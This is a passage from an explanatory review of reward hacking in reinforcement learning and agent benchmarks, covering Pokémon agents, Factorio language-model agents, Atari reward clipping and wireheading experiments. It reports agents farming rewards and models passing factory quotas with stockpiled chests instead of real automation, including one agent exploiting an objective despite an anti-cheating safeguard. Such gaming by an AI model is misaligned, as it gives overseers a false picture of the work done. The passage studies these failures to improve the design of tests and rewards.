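| Healing | 2.5 times the fraction of its full health that a Pokémon regains, added up over the party |
| Levels | 0.5 · min(*L*, (*L* − 22)/4 + 22), where *L* is the sum of the party's levels |

The level term should encourage the agent to train its Pokémon early on without spending the rest of the episode on it. Up to a total of 22 levels, each level adds half a point. Beyond 22, each adds only an eighth. At 40 total levels the term is therefore worth

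$$0.5 \times \left(\frac{40-22}{4} + 22\right) = 0.5 \times 26.5 = 13.25$$

and not the 20 points that a constant rate would give. But the curve never becomes any flatter than that. Six Pokémon at level 100, the highest the game allows, would be worth 83.25 points. It is a reduced rate, not a saturating term, so if the agent can gain 16 levels in less time than it takes to complete one event, it still does better by fighting for levels. The designers chose 22 as a sensible level for facing the second gym leader, yet the formula applies it to the whole party. Six feeble Pokémon at level 4 already exceed it.

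The healing term has no reduced rate, and it rewards health gained without penalizing health lost. Bringing one Pokémon from no health to full health earns 2.5 points, more than completing an event. The agent can therefore lose health in battles and be rewarded for restoring it.

Agents that started with a Pokémon called Bulbasaur found a way to collect healing rewards almost indefinitely. In the caves of Mt. Moon they fought wild Zubats, which restore their own health by draining an opponent's. Bulbasaur has a similar move, so both sides kept recovering and the battle hardly ever ended. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center and collected another healing reward. These agents reached Mt. Moon in 94% of test episodes but never reached the next milestone, Cerulean City. They healed about 399 times per episode, compared with about 13 for the standard agent, which starts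 with Squirtle.

Pleines and colleagues removed the healing, level and navigation terms one at a time, and also made the navigation reward ten times larger. They trained each version five times. The table gives the average share of test episodes in which the agent passed each point.

| Version | Reached Mt. Moon | Reached Cerulean City | Beat the second gym leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle, all four terms | 97% | 85% | 27% |
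| Squirtle, no healing reward | 97% | 91% | 7% |
| Squirtle, no level reward | 91% | 79% | 31% |
| Squirtle, tenfold navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Squirtle, no navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur, all four terms | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| Charmander, all four terms | 67% | 53% | 2% |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 92% | 88% | 0% |

**Healing.** Without the healing reward, the Bulbasaur agents reached Cerulean City in 26% of episodes, which is good evidence that the reward had been holding them back. Results from the standard agent show why the designers wanted the reward. Without it, visits to Pokémon Centers fell from about 19 per episode to almost none. A player whose whole party faints restarts at the last Center visited, so when this happened, these agents had to walk back from the starting town. They still reached Cerulean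 City, but rarely beat the gym leader there.

The same reward was therefore useful with one starting Pokémon and very harmful with another. Testing only with Squirtle would not have revealed the problem. The researchers didn't try penalizing lost health, as the Dota 2 designers had. That would have removed the net gain from the Zubat battles, but it would also have given the agent less direct encouragement to visit a Center.

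Averages can also hide this kind of failure. In at least one of five training runs, some agents with other starting conditions learned to fight near home and have the player's mother heal their Pokémon. When agents could choose their own starter, they beat the first gym leader in 79% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Four nearly perfect runs and one complete failure would give those numbers, but a reader who saw only the average might infer moderate skill in all five.

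Without a navigation reward, the Pokémon agent visited about 35 coordinates and achieved nothing. With ten times the usual navigation reward, completing an event was worth only as much as visiting 40 new coordinates, instead of 400. The agent therefore avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking, and it beat the first gym leader in only 4% of episodes.

This agent visited 3,284 coordinates on average, compared with 4,275 for the standard agent, although the standard agent's figure varied a lot between runs. It probably explored no more because skipping battles kept it out of the later areas. Skipping battles also shortened its episodes, because the designers gave the agent 2,048 more steps for every event it completed. The discount factor of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of only about 333 steps, so the prospect of extra time at the end of an episode had little effect on the agent's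 behavior. Increasing the reward for a quantity can thus produce less of it if the agent has to do something else first to make more available.

**Levels.** Removing the level reward gave the best result of any change to the reward, with an average of 4.6 of seven milestones instead of 4.2. This suggests that the agent didn't need the term, though five runs with large differences between them can't prove that it was harmful. The strongest Pokémon reached about level 27 with or without the reward, probably because the battles that count as events also bring experience. The clearest difference was in party size, which averaged 3.5 Pokémon with the reward and 1.6 without it. Catching a weak Pokémon raises the party's total level, so the reward seems to have encouraged the agent to catch more Pokémon more than to train stronger ones. The researchers tested the term only by removing it, so it's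 unknown whether the threshold of 22 or the reduced rate made any difference.

**Events.** The event reward was the only term the researchers neither removed nor rescaled. Its weakness is that it gives 2 points for every event, whether or not the story requires it, so getting a potion from a bystander counts as much as beating a gym leader. The standard agent completed about 52 events per episode, slightly more than the skilled human average of about 50, but it reached only 4.2 of the seven milestones that the human players all reached. It often skipped the second gym leader, whom players don't have to beat to get to the next city. The researchers suggest that critical events may need a larger reward.

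Some of the agent's bad choices came from discounting. When it could choose its starter, it always took Charmander, although Squirtle is much better against the first gym leader. Charmander is closest, and reaching Squirtle takes one more action. Delaying the 2-point reward for choosing by one step lowers its discounted value by 0.006 points. The 2 points for beating the gym leader are more than 3,000 steps away, so their discounted value at the time of the choice is less than 0.0003. No reasonable increase in the gym leader reward would have changed this decision. The agent needed a longer horizon or some other way of connecting the choice to its consequences.

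### Penalties for going round in circles

The Pokémon and Dota 2 designers tried to find reward amounts that would make farming unattractive. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) penalised repetition directly. It trained agents on three short tasks from the start of Pokémon Red: leaving the house, walking to the tall grass and winning the first battle. Early agents paced between two tiles for small movement rewards or pressed the same button over and over, and one learned to save the game.

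Their reward table gives 20 points for reaching tall grass, 50 for winning the battle, and 0.2 for each unit of distance moved. If that means the distance covered on each step, 100 steps back and forth earn as much as reaching the grass, which would explain the pacing.

To fix this, the designers penalized repetition. The agent loses a little reward when it steps on a tile more than three times, and more after five. It also loses reward when its last 20 actions form a repetitive pattern, or when it keeps returning to the same small area. Further penalties of 0.1 and 0.2 apply after three and five presses of the same button. The designers also removed the Start and Select buttons. Large penalties had made training collapse, so they cut the penalties to about a tenth of their original size. A penalty of 0.2 just cancels the reward for moving one tile.

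The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2% to 4.7%. Mudireddy and Patibandla defined a loop as more than ten visits to one tile or more than 20 detected patterns, which is nearly what they penalised. The drop therefore shows that the agent responded to the penalties, but not that it played better. They also report that its choice of buttons became more varied, but the reward included a small bonus for variety. After training, the agents left the house in about 65% of episodes, reached the grass in 60% and won the battle in 50%. There are no matching figures for agents trained without the penalties.

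An agent gets a small bonus for breaking out of a repetitive pattern, so in principle it could start patterns in order to break them. This would increase its total reward only if the bonus were larger than the penalty for the pattern, and the paper gives neither amount.

Mudireddy and Patibandla ran a cleaner comparison that varied what the agents could see rather than the reward. They gave some agents a map of the tiles they had already visited, which Pleines and colleagues' agents also had. A reward for new tiles is hard to learn from if the agent can't tell which tiles are new. Agents with the map visited about 48 different positions per episode instead of 34, and covered 41% of the starting town instead of 12%. Both measures rose, as expected, but it is unclear why coverage more than tripled when the number of positions rose by only two-fifths.

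## Hand labour in place of automation in factory-game benchmarks

Players of the factory-building game Factorio constantly choose between working by hand and building a machine, as in the sawmill example. They start in a world of ore, coal, stone and water. Drills dig ore, furnaces smelt it into plates, assembling machines turn plates into parts, and conveyor belts carry goods between them. The eventual aim is to build a rocket, which takes far more material than a player could make by hand. Some hand work is sensible early on, because players need parts to build the first machines.

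*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) turns the game Factorio into a test for language models. The model writes a short Python program, the game runs it, and the model reads the output and error messages before writing the next one. The program can call functions that craft an item by hand, put items into a machine or chest, or join two machines with a belt. Carrying plates to a machine takes only a few lines of code, while a belt also needs a clear route.

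The benchmark has two settings. In open play, the researchers ask the model to build the largest factory it can in 5,000 steps. In lab play, they give it a supply of machines, unlock every technology and set a quota for one product. The quota is 16 a minute for solid goods, such as gear wheels, and 250 a minute for fluids. The original 24 lab tasks range from mining iron ore, which needs at most two machines, to making an advanced science pack, which needs nearly a hundred. Hopkins and colleagues later published a version with 33 lab tasks at the NeurIPS conference.

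### What the production score counts

Open play has two measures. Milestones count the first time an agent makes each kind of item or researches each technology, so repetition earns nothing. The production score has no limit. At time *t* it is

$$PS(t) = \sum_i V(i)\,\bigl(P_i(t) - C_i(t)\bigr)$$

where *P* is the total amount of item *i* produced so far, *C* is the amount consumed and *V* is the item's price. Iron ore is worth 3.1 and copper ore 3.6. The price of a manufactured item comes from its cheapest recipe:

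$$V = 1.025^{\,n-2} \times (\text{value of ingredients}) + \ln(e+1)\sqrt{C_r}$$

Here *n* is the number of different ingredients, *e* is the energy the recipe needs and *C*ᵣ is the base cost of the ingredients. Suppose a recipe uses two ingredients worth 10 in total and *e* = 1. Making the product adds about 12.2 to the score and using up the ingredients removes 10, for a net gain of about 2.2.

As written, the formula does not depend on how the agent made an item, and Hopkins and colleagues mention no exclusion for hand-made goods. A gear wheel crafted by hand therefore counts as much as one from an assembling machine. This matches the version of the sawmill example in which all wood counts, so over a long run an agent scores more with machines than by hand.

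In open play, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest median score, 293,206. It researched electric drills, and after it began using them around step 3,000, its score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Llama 3.3 70B, which never built a production line of more than three machines, scored 54,998. Gemini 2.0 at one point crafted over 300 wooden chests by hand in 100 steps. A factory would have earned much more over 5,000 steps, so the score didn't make this apparent hand-labour loop the best policy.

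### Carrying goods to meet a quota

In the first lab-play tests of the *Factorio Learning Environment*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best but completed only seven of the 24 tasks. The developers repeated the evaluation in September 2025 for version 0.3.0. *FLE v0.3*, the Hacker News announcement by the developer noddybear, lists Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 as the leading models tested. Each run lasted up to 64 steps, and a model passed a task if any of its eight attempts succeeded.

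Claude came first, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Grok. For the first time, models passed some tasks in the harder half of the set, which can involve more than a dozen ingredients. Open-source models matched the best results from May 2025 and succeeded in making electronic circuits, steel, sulfur and plastic.

But on the more complex tasks, many of the successful agents carried goods between machines themselves and used chests as buffers to keep machines supplied for a while, instead of building fully automated factories. In the announcement, noddybear says most of the models used such "semi-manual strategies". Neither account gives the share of successful runs that relied on them, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better factories.

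An example in the *Factorio Learning Environment* release notes shows why chests are tempting. An agent has to make 16 gear wheels a minute, each from two iron plates. It builds drills and furnaces that fill two chests with plates, then puts an assembling machine more than 20 tiles away. The chests block its first attempt to join the two sites with a belt. It removes them, but a third chest, beside the assembling machine, blocks the second attempt. The belt works once the agent removes that chest too. At any point before that, the agent could have carried a load of plates across by hand and met the quota for a while.

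### How long a chest can hide missing production

The quota is an amount per minute, so counting the gear wheels in a chest doesn't show whether the factory meets it. If the test only counted them, an agent could craft 16 by hand and pass. The environment therefore has a holdout period of 60 seconds of game time, during which the agent must leave the factory alone. This prevents the agent from crafting or delivering anything during the test, but the agent can still fill chests beforehand.

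At 16 items a minute, a chest of 16 hides one minute of missing production. If the factory really supplies 12 of the 16, the shortage is only four a minute, so the same chest hides it for four minutes. In general, a buffer of *B* items lasts

$$\frac{B}{q-s}$$

minutes, where *q* is the required rate and *s* is the rate at which the factory replaces what it uses. The holdout must last longer than this, which is hardest to ensure when the factory falls only slightly short.

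Buffers can be large. In the gear-wheel example, the agent's program requests 351 plates from each of the two chests. If both held that many, the 702 plates would make 351 gear wheels, enough for nearly 22 minutes at the required rate. The table shows which methods would pass if the test required an average of 16 new gear wheels a minute over the whole holdout.

| How the agent makes gear wheels | 1 minute alone | 10 minutes alone | 30 minutes alone |
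|---|---|---|---|
| Crafts them by hand | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Fills a chest with 32 plates for the machine | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Fills chests with 702 plates for the machine | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Runs a belt from working furnaces | Passes | Passes | Passes, if the power lasts |

The condition in the last row matters because the agent in the example hand-fuels the boiler that powers the factory, first with 20 pieces of coal and later with 30. None of the programs shown builds a coal supply, so even this factory would eventually stop.

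The original paper already used a 60-second holdout, and agents still found semi-manual ways to pass. Hopkins and colleagues say production was measured during the 60 seconds, whereas the *Factorio Learning Environment* release notes say the quota was tested afterwards. If it was tested afterwards, the supplies in the chest have to last through both the holdout and the test. In the original version, an agent also had to pass after only one of its steps, so it could use the others to stock up.

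The developers expect higher quotas to make manual logistics unworkable. In a one-minute test, the agent must set aside ingredients for 16 items to meet a quota of 16, and a hundred times as much to meet a quota of 1,600. A factory can grow by adding machines, but an agent working by hand has a limited number of steps to gather and deliver goods. However, the quota would have to rise a long way before manual logistics became unworkable. The 702 plates in the example are enough for a one-minute quota of up to 351 gear wheels, provided the agent places four assembling machines, which can each make 90 a minute. The function for filling a chest also takes a quantity, so a larger delivery need not take more code.

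A longer holdout has the same effect on stockpiling as a higher quota, without requiring a bigger factory. Ten minutes at 16 items a minute and one minute at 160 both require ingredients for 160 items. The higher quota also makes the task harder for agents that automate properly, because they need ten times the capacity. But a ten-minute test after each of 64 steps would add more than ten hours of game time to a run, although the developers could reserve the long test for factories that pass a short one.

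Checking that the factory makes plates as fast as it uses them might be quicker than a holdout, and it would catch an agent drawing on a stockpile it had stopped refilling. But it would miss an agent that carries plates by hand from the chest the furnaces fill to the chest the assembling machine empties. A long enough holdout would reveal that the two chests aren't connected, because the second would run out once the agent stopped carrying plates to it.

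### Gaming the test or struggling with the task

In the *Factorio Learning Environment* release notes, the developers call semi-manual play a local optimum, in which agents avoid the harder step of full automation. The developers prompted existing models with a goal and didn't train them on the quota, so the term fits less naturally than it would for a trained agent. The three causes of a hand-labour loop in the sawmill example don't carry over directly either, because they all concern what an agent learns from reward. Hopkins and colleagues saw no direct examples of reward hacking in their tests, but cautioned that they had applied little optimisation pressure.

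Limited ability is a plausible explanation for the hand labour. In the 2025 evaluation, about 23% of Claude Opus 4.1's steps and 41% of Grok 4's produced errors. Almost all of Claude's errors came from losing track of the game state rather than from invalid code. Agents often misplaced a machine and then couldn't repair the damage. For a model that has trouble laying belts, carrying plates by hand may be the only way to make progress. A limit of 64 steps makes this worse, because each failed connection uses up steps.

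Lack of ability can't fully explain the hand labour. In the original tests, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 built simple automated lines when a lab task demanded them, but rarely tried to in open play, where they had to set their own objectives. The models in version 0.3.0 could also see after each step whether they had met the quota, so even without training, a model could try one method after another and settle for the first that passed.

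To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same model the same tasks with 64 steps and with 256, using a holdout that outlasts any chest the model could fill, and tell the model about the holdout. If it builds working belts within 64 steps, it could have automated before and took the shortcut because the test allowed it. If it fails with 64 steps but succeeds with 256, the step budget was the problem. If it fails with both, it probably lacks the skill. The researchers should first confirm with a script that full automation is possible in 64 steps. Comparing the two published evaluations can't separate the explanations, because the developers changed the models as well as the number of steps.

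A different experiment would show whether training with the quota itself causes a model to rely on hand labour. Researchers could train one copy of a model with a one-minute holdout and another with a much longer holdout, then test both with the longer holdout. If only the first copy relied increasingly on chests during training, the reward would be the likely cause.

The models in these evaluations are now at least a year old. In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the newer Claude Sonnet 5 in the same environment for seven days. It researched 24 of 196 technologies and was still making progress at the end. Because this result measures research rather than lab-play quotas, it doesn't show whether newer models still carry goods by hand. In a separate run, Karten and colleagues saw an agent exploit the measured objective despite a safeguard against cheating, so an agent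 can game a score without being trained on it.

### Training an agent to build a factory

Training needs far more play than testing, and Factorio normally runs at 60 updates a second. Beurskens, Tomilin and Simão (2026), in *Factoriax*, consider that too slow for reinforcement learning, so they wrote a simplified factory game that runs on graphics processors. A training run of a billion steps can take about eight minutes on one data-centre processor. A single copy of Factorio at normal speed would take about 193 days to simulate as many updates.

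The first task is to build and place a rocket within 2,000 steps. The rocket needs 100 hulls and 100 engine units, too many to make by hand in that time. The agent can earn one point per episode for each of 25 achievements. Ten training runs of ten billion steps each averaged 17.7 points, and none produced a rocket. The agents learned to craft machines and place them on the map, but never connected them into even a partly working factory. A scripted agent earned all 25 points on each of 16 maps.

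The achievements help explain this result. Eighteen of the 25 require only holding some ore or placing machines, such as six miners or ten conveyor belts. None directly rewards connecting the machines. Rewarding each achievement only once kept the agents from piling up belts without limit, but they got no reward for placing belts usefully until a finished product came out.

Beurskens and colleagues blame poor exploration, arguing, for example, that agents seldom discover engine units because no achievement encourages them to collect copper. Their list of achievements doesn't quite fit that account, since it includes one for holding every kind of ore and two for placing mechanical arms, which need copper. The discount factor of 0.99 may also matter, because it makes a point 1,000 steps away worth only about 0.00004. Calculating the script's discounted return would show whether the training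 objective also favoured building the factory.

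## Controlled experiments on proxy rewards and bounded rewards

When a model carries plates by hand in a factory game, the cause could be the test, a lack of skill or too few steps. Researchers can separate these causes by keeping the environment fixed and changing one thing at a time, such as the size of the agent or the limit on its reward. Two older experiments did this with networks that are small by current standards, but their results are still useful for testing a reward or deciding where to limit it.

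### More capable agents with the same reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulators: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each paired with a true reward that the agent never received, and varied the number of parameters in the agent's network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy.

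One of the sudden drops happened on a simulated motorway where the agent controlled a car waiting to merge. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic a little, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ten cars are on the motorway, one is waiting to join, and each has 2,000 metres to go. If it joins and all eleven drive at 20 metres per second, every journey takes 100 seconds. If it stops and the other ten drive at 23 metres per second, the average speed of all eleven rises to 20.9. But if the stopped car is still waiting ten minutes later, the average journey takes more than 130 seconds.

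Pan and colleagues also made agents more capable without enlarging them. When they gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell. In Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky flying too lightly, both rewards rose early in training, but the true reward later fell. They had classed this proxy as harmless when they varied only network size. A designer who tests a reward on a small agent or in a short run can therefore approve one that fails later.

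The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, even in agents that were hacking the proxy, so checking whether they rise together would not have prevented the hacking. The researchers also tried to detect hacking by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where guessing scores 50%.

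The count of five failures depends partly on how the researchers defined the true reward. In the insulin simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than it saved. This counts as a failure only for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment.

### Clipping each reward in Atari games

Pan and colleagues did not cap their proxies. The best-known limit on rewards is in DQN, a program for playing Atari games that Mnih and colleagues described in 2015. Scores in these games have very different scales. No reward in Pong exceeds 1, but a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. DQN clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same training settings would work for all games.

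van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, point out that an agent trained this way maximises how often it scores instead of how much. They give 25 points as the value of a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man. By the game's own score, a 1,600-point ghost is worth 64 pellets. With the clip it is worth one, so the agent should ignore the ghost if it could eat two pellets in the same time.

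They compared an improved version of DQN that used the clip with one that received the full rewards. Full rewards make learning unstable, so the second agent also used Pop-Art, their method for continually rescaling the values the network learns to predict. The table gives average scores over 100 games.

| Game | Clipped rewards | Full rewards with Pop-Art | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 | 6,952 |
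| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 | 12,017 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 | 5,229 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 | 10,250 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the agent with full rewards learned to hunt them. In Time Pilot, however, the clipped agent scored more over a whole game. It ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer. The agent with full rewards learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that shortsightedness contributed to this result, because a discount factor of 0.99 made both agents consider only the next dozen or so seconds.

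The agent with full rewards did at least as well as the one with clipped rewards in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4%. Clipping therefore changed the best strategy in some games but was not better or worse overall. But van Hasselt and colleagues removed the clip and added Pop-Art at the same time, so we can't tell from the scores alone which change mattered. The descriptions of play in Ms. Pac-Man and Time Pilot are better evidence, because they match the clip's effect on the reward.

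*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) comes closer to isolating the effect of clipping. It reports scores, as a percentage of human performance, for agents that each trained on all 57 games at once. With Pop-Art, the median score was 110% with clipping and 101% without clipping. Without Pop-Art, the median barely reached 60% with clipping and was close to 0% without clipping. Clipping apparently helped mainly by keeping rewards on a scale the network could learn from.

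*Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that clipping tends to work in Atari because many of the games are designed in a way that suits collecting many rewards, whatever their size. That strategy would be harmful in a game where small rewards are easy to farm. Pan and colleagues cite a 2019 report by Toromanoff and colleagues of agents that looped to collect a small repeated reward in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

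According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), later Atari agents usually left the rewards unchanged and compressed the values the network learns. If the compression curve always rises, then at least when outcomes are deterministic, the action with the highest value keeps the highest value and a large reward remains larger than a small one.

### A reward that can total at most 0.75

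In the preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer tested a reward capped over the whole episode instead of at each step. The agent plays one of two small grid games. In DoorKey it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, although the shortest solution usually takes about 17. In KeyCorridor it has to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Success earns up to 1 point, and slower solutions earn less.

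The agent also has three needs, loosely modelled on hunger: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each is a number between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows by a fixed amount on every step. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key resets the need to grasp to zero, and opening the door does the same for the need to open. The drive *D* is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the agent earns reward when the drive falls:

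$$D_t = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2, \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

At the start *D* is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. Picking up the key straight away removes the grasp term and earns about 0.25. If the need has no time to grow, picking up the key again earns nothing.

The rewards over an episode of *T* steps telescope, as potential-based shaping does:

$$r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1} = D_0 - \gamma^{T-1}D_T - (1-\gamma)\bigl(D_1+\gamma D_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-2}D_{T-1}\bigr)$$

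A sum of squares can't be negative, so the two subtracted terms can't increase the total. Therefore, no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs in an episode.

The reward is not quite potential-based, because it omits the discount factor and the final drive needn't be zero. With γ at 0.99, the agent in effect receives a penalty of about 1% of its current drive on every step, so it has a reason to keep its needs low. It can also lose more than it can gain. If all three needs are at their maximum when the episode ends, the undiscounted total is 0.75 − 3, or −2.25.

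### Farming with and without the limit

Metoyer trained agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, usually with 20 runs per setting. For comparison, some agents received a fixed bonus for every pick-up, door change and new view, with no limit. In all 20 runs, the agents farmed these bonuses, picking up the key about 297 times per episode, or once every two steps, and earning about 77 points. Finishing the task earns at most 1 point and ends the episode, so agents could earn more by farming.

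Rewarding each event only once per episode removed that incentive. In an early version of this control, all ten runs crossed Metoyer's threshold for farming, but replays showed that the agents were prolonging episodes instead of repeating events. In a corrected version, all 20 runs solved the task and none farmed.

The bounded reward gave mixed results. A run in the table counts as farming if the agent didn't solve the task and ended training with more than five repeated pick-ups or door changes per episode.

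| Growth of each need per step | DoorKey runs that farmed | KeyCorridor runs that farmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 | Not tested |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 | Not tested |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20, in each of two rounds | 0 of 20 |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 | Not tested |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10, in an earlier round | 0 of 20 |

In KeyCorridor, agents did pick up the key repeatedly early in training. At the fastest growth, the median run peaked at about 28 pick-ups per episode. By the end, nearly all had stopped, and every run solved the task. Agents also learned this game faster, but Metoyer didn't test whether that was why they stopped picking up the key repeatedly.

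Farming was a poor choice in DoorKey too. At a growth of 1/20, the needs fill within ten steps if the agent ignores them, and the total is −2.25. If the agent keeps dropping the key and picking it up, the grasp need stays near zero and the total is about −1.25. On each of 200 sampled layouts, Metoyer found a route that solved the task and earned at least 1.21. The best of these routes almost always included one extra pick-up, so repeating the pick-up once was useful.

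These totals suggest a local optimum, in which an agent that hasn't learned to reach the goal relieves the nearest need instead. One experiment counts against a simple version of that explanation. Metoyer predicted that farming becomes established before the agent first finds the goal, and that starting agents in the goal's room early in training would therefore prevent it. Farming occurred in 10 of 20 runs with this starting position and in 9 of 20 without it.

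Letting needs grow also brought no clear benefit. With zero growth, a need never returns once the agent has relieved it, so the scheme works much like rewarding each need only once. Agents trained this way first solved DoorKey after a median of about 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 at a growth of 1/160 and 222,000 at 1/640. Faster growth therefore didn't consistently speed up learning. In these games, a designer could have avoided the farming by rewarding the relief of each need only once.

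**Advantage normalization.** Farming also depended on whether PPO rescaled its advantage estimates, which measure how much better each action turned out than expected. Many versions of PPO rescale these estimates within each small batch so that every batch has the same average and spread, and all the DoorKey runs in the table did this. At a growth of 1/40, 27 of 60 runs farmed with rescaling and none of 60 did without it. Metoyer hadn't predicted this difference, but it appeared again in a new test with the prediction fixed in advance, where 9 of 20 runs farmed with rescaling and none of 20 did without it.

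Turning off the rescaling isn't a general remedy, because the 20 runs that farmed the unlimited bonus had trained without it. Rescaling also helps agents learn from rare rewards. When agents received only the task's own reward, 11 of 20 runs solved DoorKey with rescaling and none did without it.

### An action that resets the needs

Metoyer next gave agents an action that sets all three needs to zero, and calls this wireheading, a term for an agent tampering with its own reward signal. The limit of 0.75 still applies, since a reset only lowers the drive. The table gives the number of DoorKey runs that solved the task.

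| Growth and normalization | With the reset action | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/160, on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40, on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Total | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

In KeyCorridor, all 20 runs without the reset action solved the task, and none of the runs with it did. The reward doesn't explain these failures, because an agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75. On all 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, resetting the needs once or twice and then solving the task gave a discounted return of at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7. On a smaller grid where Metoyer could compute the best policy, the reset improved the return by less than 0.05.

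The agents acted nearly at random and did not simply repeat the reset. An agent choosing uniformly among its seven actions would use the reset on 14% of steps. The trained agents used it on 6% to 10% of steps at the slower growth rate and on 19% to 27% at the faster rate. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task, not that it learned to tamper.

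One probable reason is that resets took away the reward for progress. Picking up the key at the start earns about 0.25, but during the trained agents' episodes the drive averaged only 0.02 to 0.04, so picking it up could usually earn no more than that. That left the agents little to learn from except the rare reward for success. But this can't be the whole explanation, because agents that could supply the bounded reward to themselves did worse than agents with no extra reward. With normalization on, agents that received only the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 for agents with the bounded reward, slow growth and a reset. In KeyCorridor the figures were 20 and 0.

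Metoyer offers another hypothesis but didn't test it. An agent acting at random uses the reset about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which keeps its needs low and already earns most of the possible 0.75. The frequent small rewards from resets may outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal, especially when normalization puts both on the same scale. The agents reached the goal by chance in 79 of 80 runs, but only seven runs showed signs that the agent had learned to reach it and then lost the skill.

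A charge for using the reset solved the problem. With a growth of 1/160 and normalization on, success rose as follows.

| Cost of each reset | Runs that solved DoorKey | Share of steps spent on resets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On the smaller grid, the best policy stopped using the reset at a penalty of about 0.011 per reset, so the learner may stop using it at a similar value. An agent acting at random resets 91 times per episode, which loses it about 9 points at a penalty of 0.1 but only 0.9 at 0.01, so the larger penalty also strongly favors resetting less. Even at 0.1, agents learned more slowly than those that had no reset action.

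Metoyer had expected the opposite result at this cost, with about three of 20 runs solving the task. Nine of the 23 hypotheses failed, including this one and the predictions about starting in the goal's room, faster learning from growing needs, and farming in KeyCorridor. Metoyer had also devised a formula to predict farming from the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the bonus. Lowering the discount factor to 0.95 cut the formula's value from 0.76 to 0.28, but seven of ten runs farmed either way. Without normalization, no run farmed at any bonus size. When the reset was available, every run used it repeatedly, with or without normalization.

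Reporting these failures makes the study more credible, although the dates on which Metoyer fixed the predictions are self-reported. The evidence comes from two tiny games and essentially one configuration of PPO. Metoyer didn't vary the setting that rewards PPO for acting randomly, which could matter a great deal because the failed agents act almost at random. Other researchers could check this quickly, since the four main rounds of training took about 13 hours on one computer. The study is good evidence that a limit on total reward doesn't guarantee an agent will learn the task, but weak evidence about how often such failures occur.

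### Squashing a learned preference score

In language-model training, the usual bounded reward applies to a whole answer. Developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The score is a proxy for quality, and long or confident answers can score higher than their quality warrants. Fu and colleagues prefer a sigmoid of the difference between an answer's score *r* and the reference score *r*ref. This sigmoid gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference.

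| *r* − *r*ref | Reward | Gain from one more point of score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 |

An answer that already seems very likely to beat the reference therefore has almost nothing to gain from a higher score.

Fu and colleagues compared the sigmoid with seven other methods on Gemma2-2B, a small language model, and had a larger model judge the answers. The table shows some of the scores on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and answer lengths on a separate benchmark.

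| Training reward | MT-Bench score | Answer length, compared with the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.56 | 1.0 |
| Unmodified score | 1.93 | 2.2 |
| Score kept within one standard deviation of its running mean | 1.26 | 3.4 |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 4.82 | 1.7 |
| Unmodified score from an averaged reward model | 4.73 | 1.2 |
| Score rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 4.88 | 1.3 |
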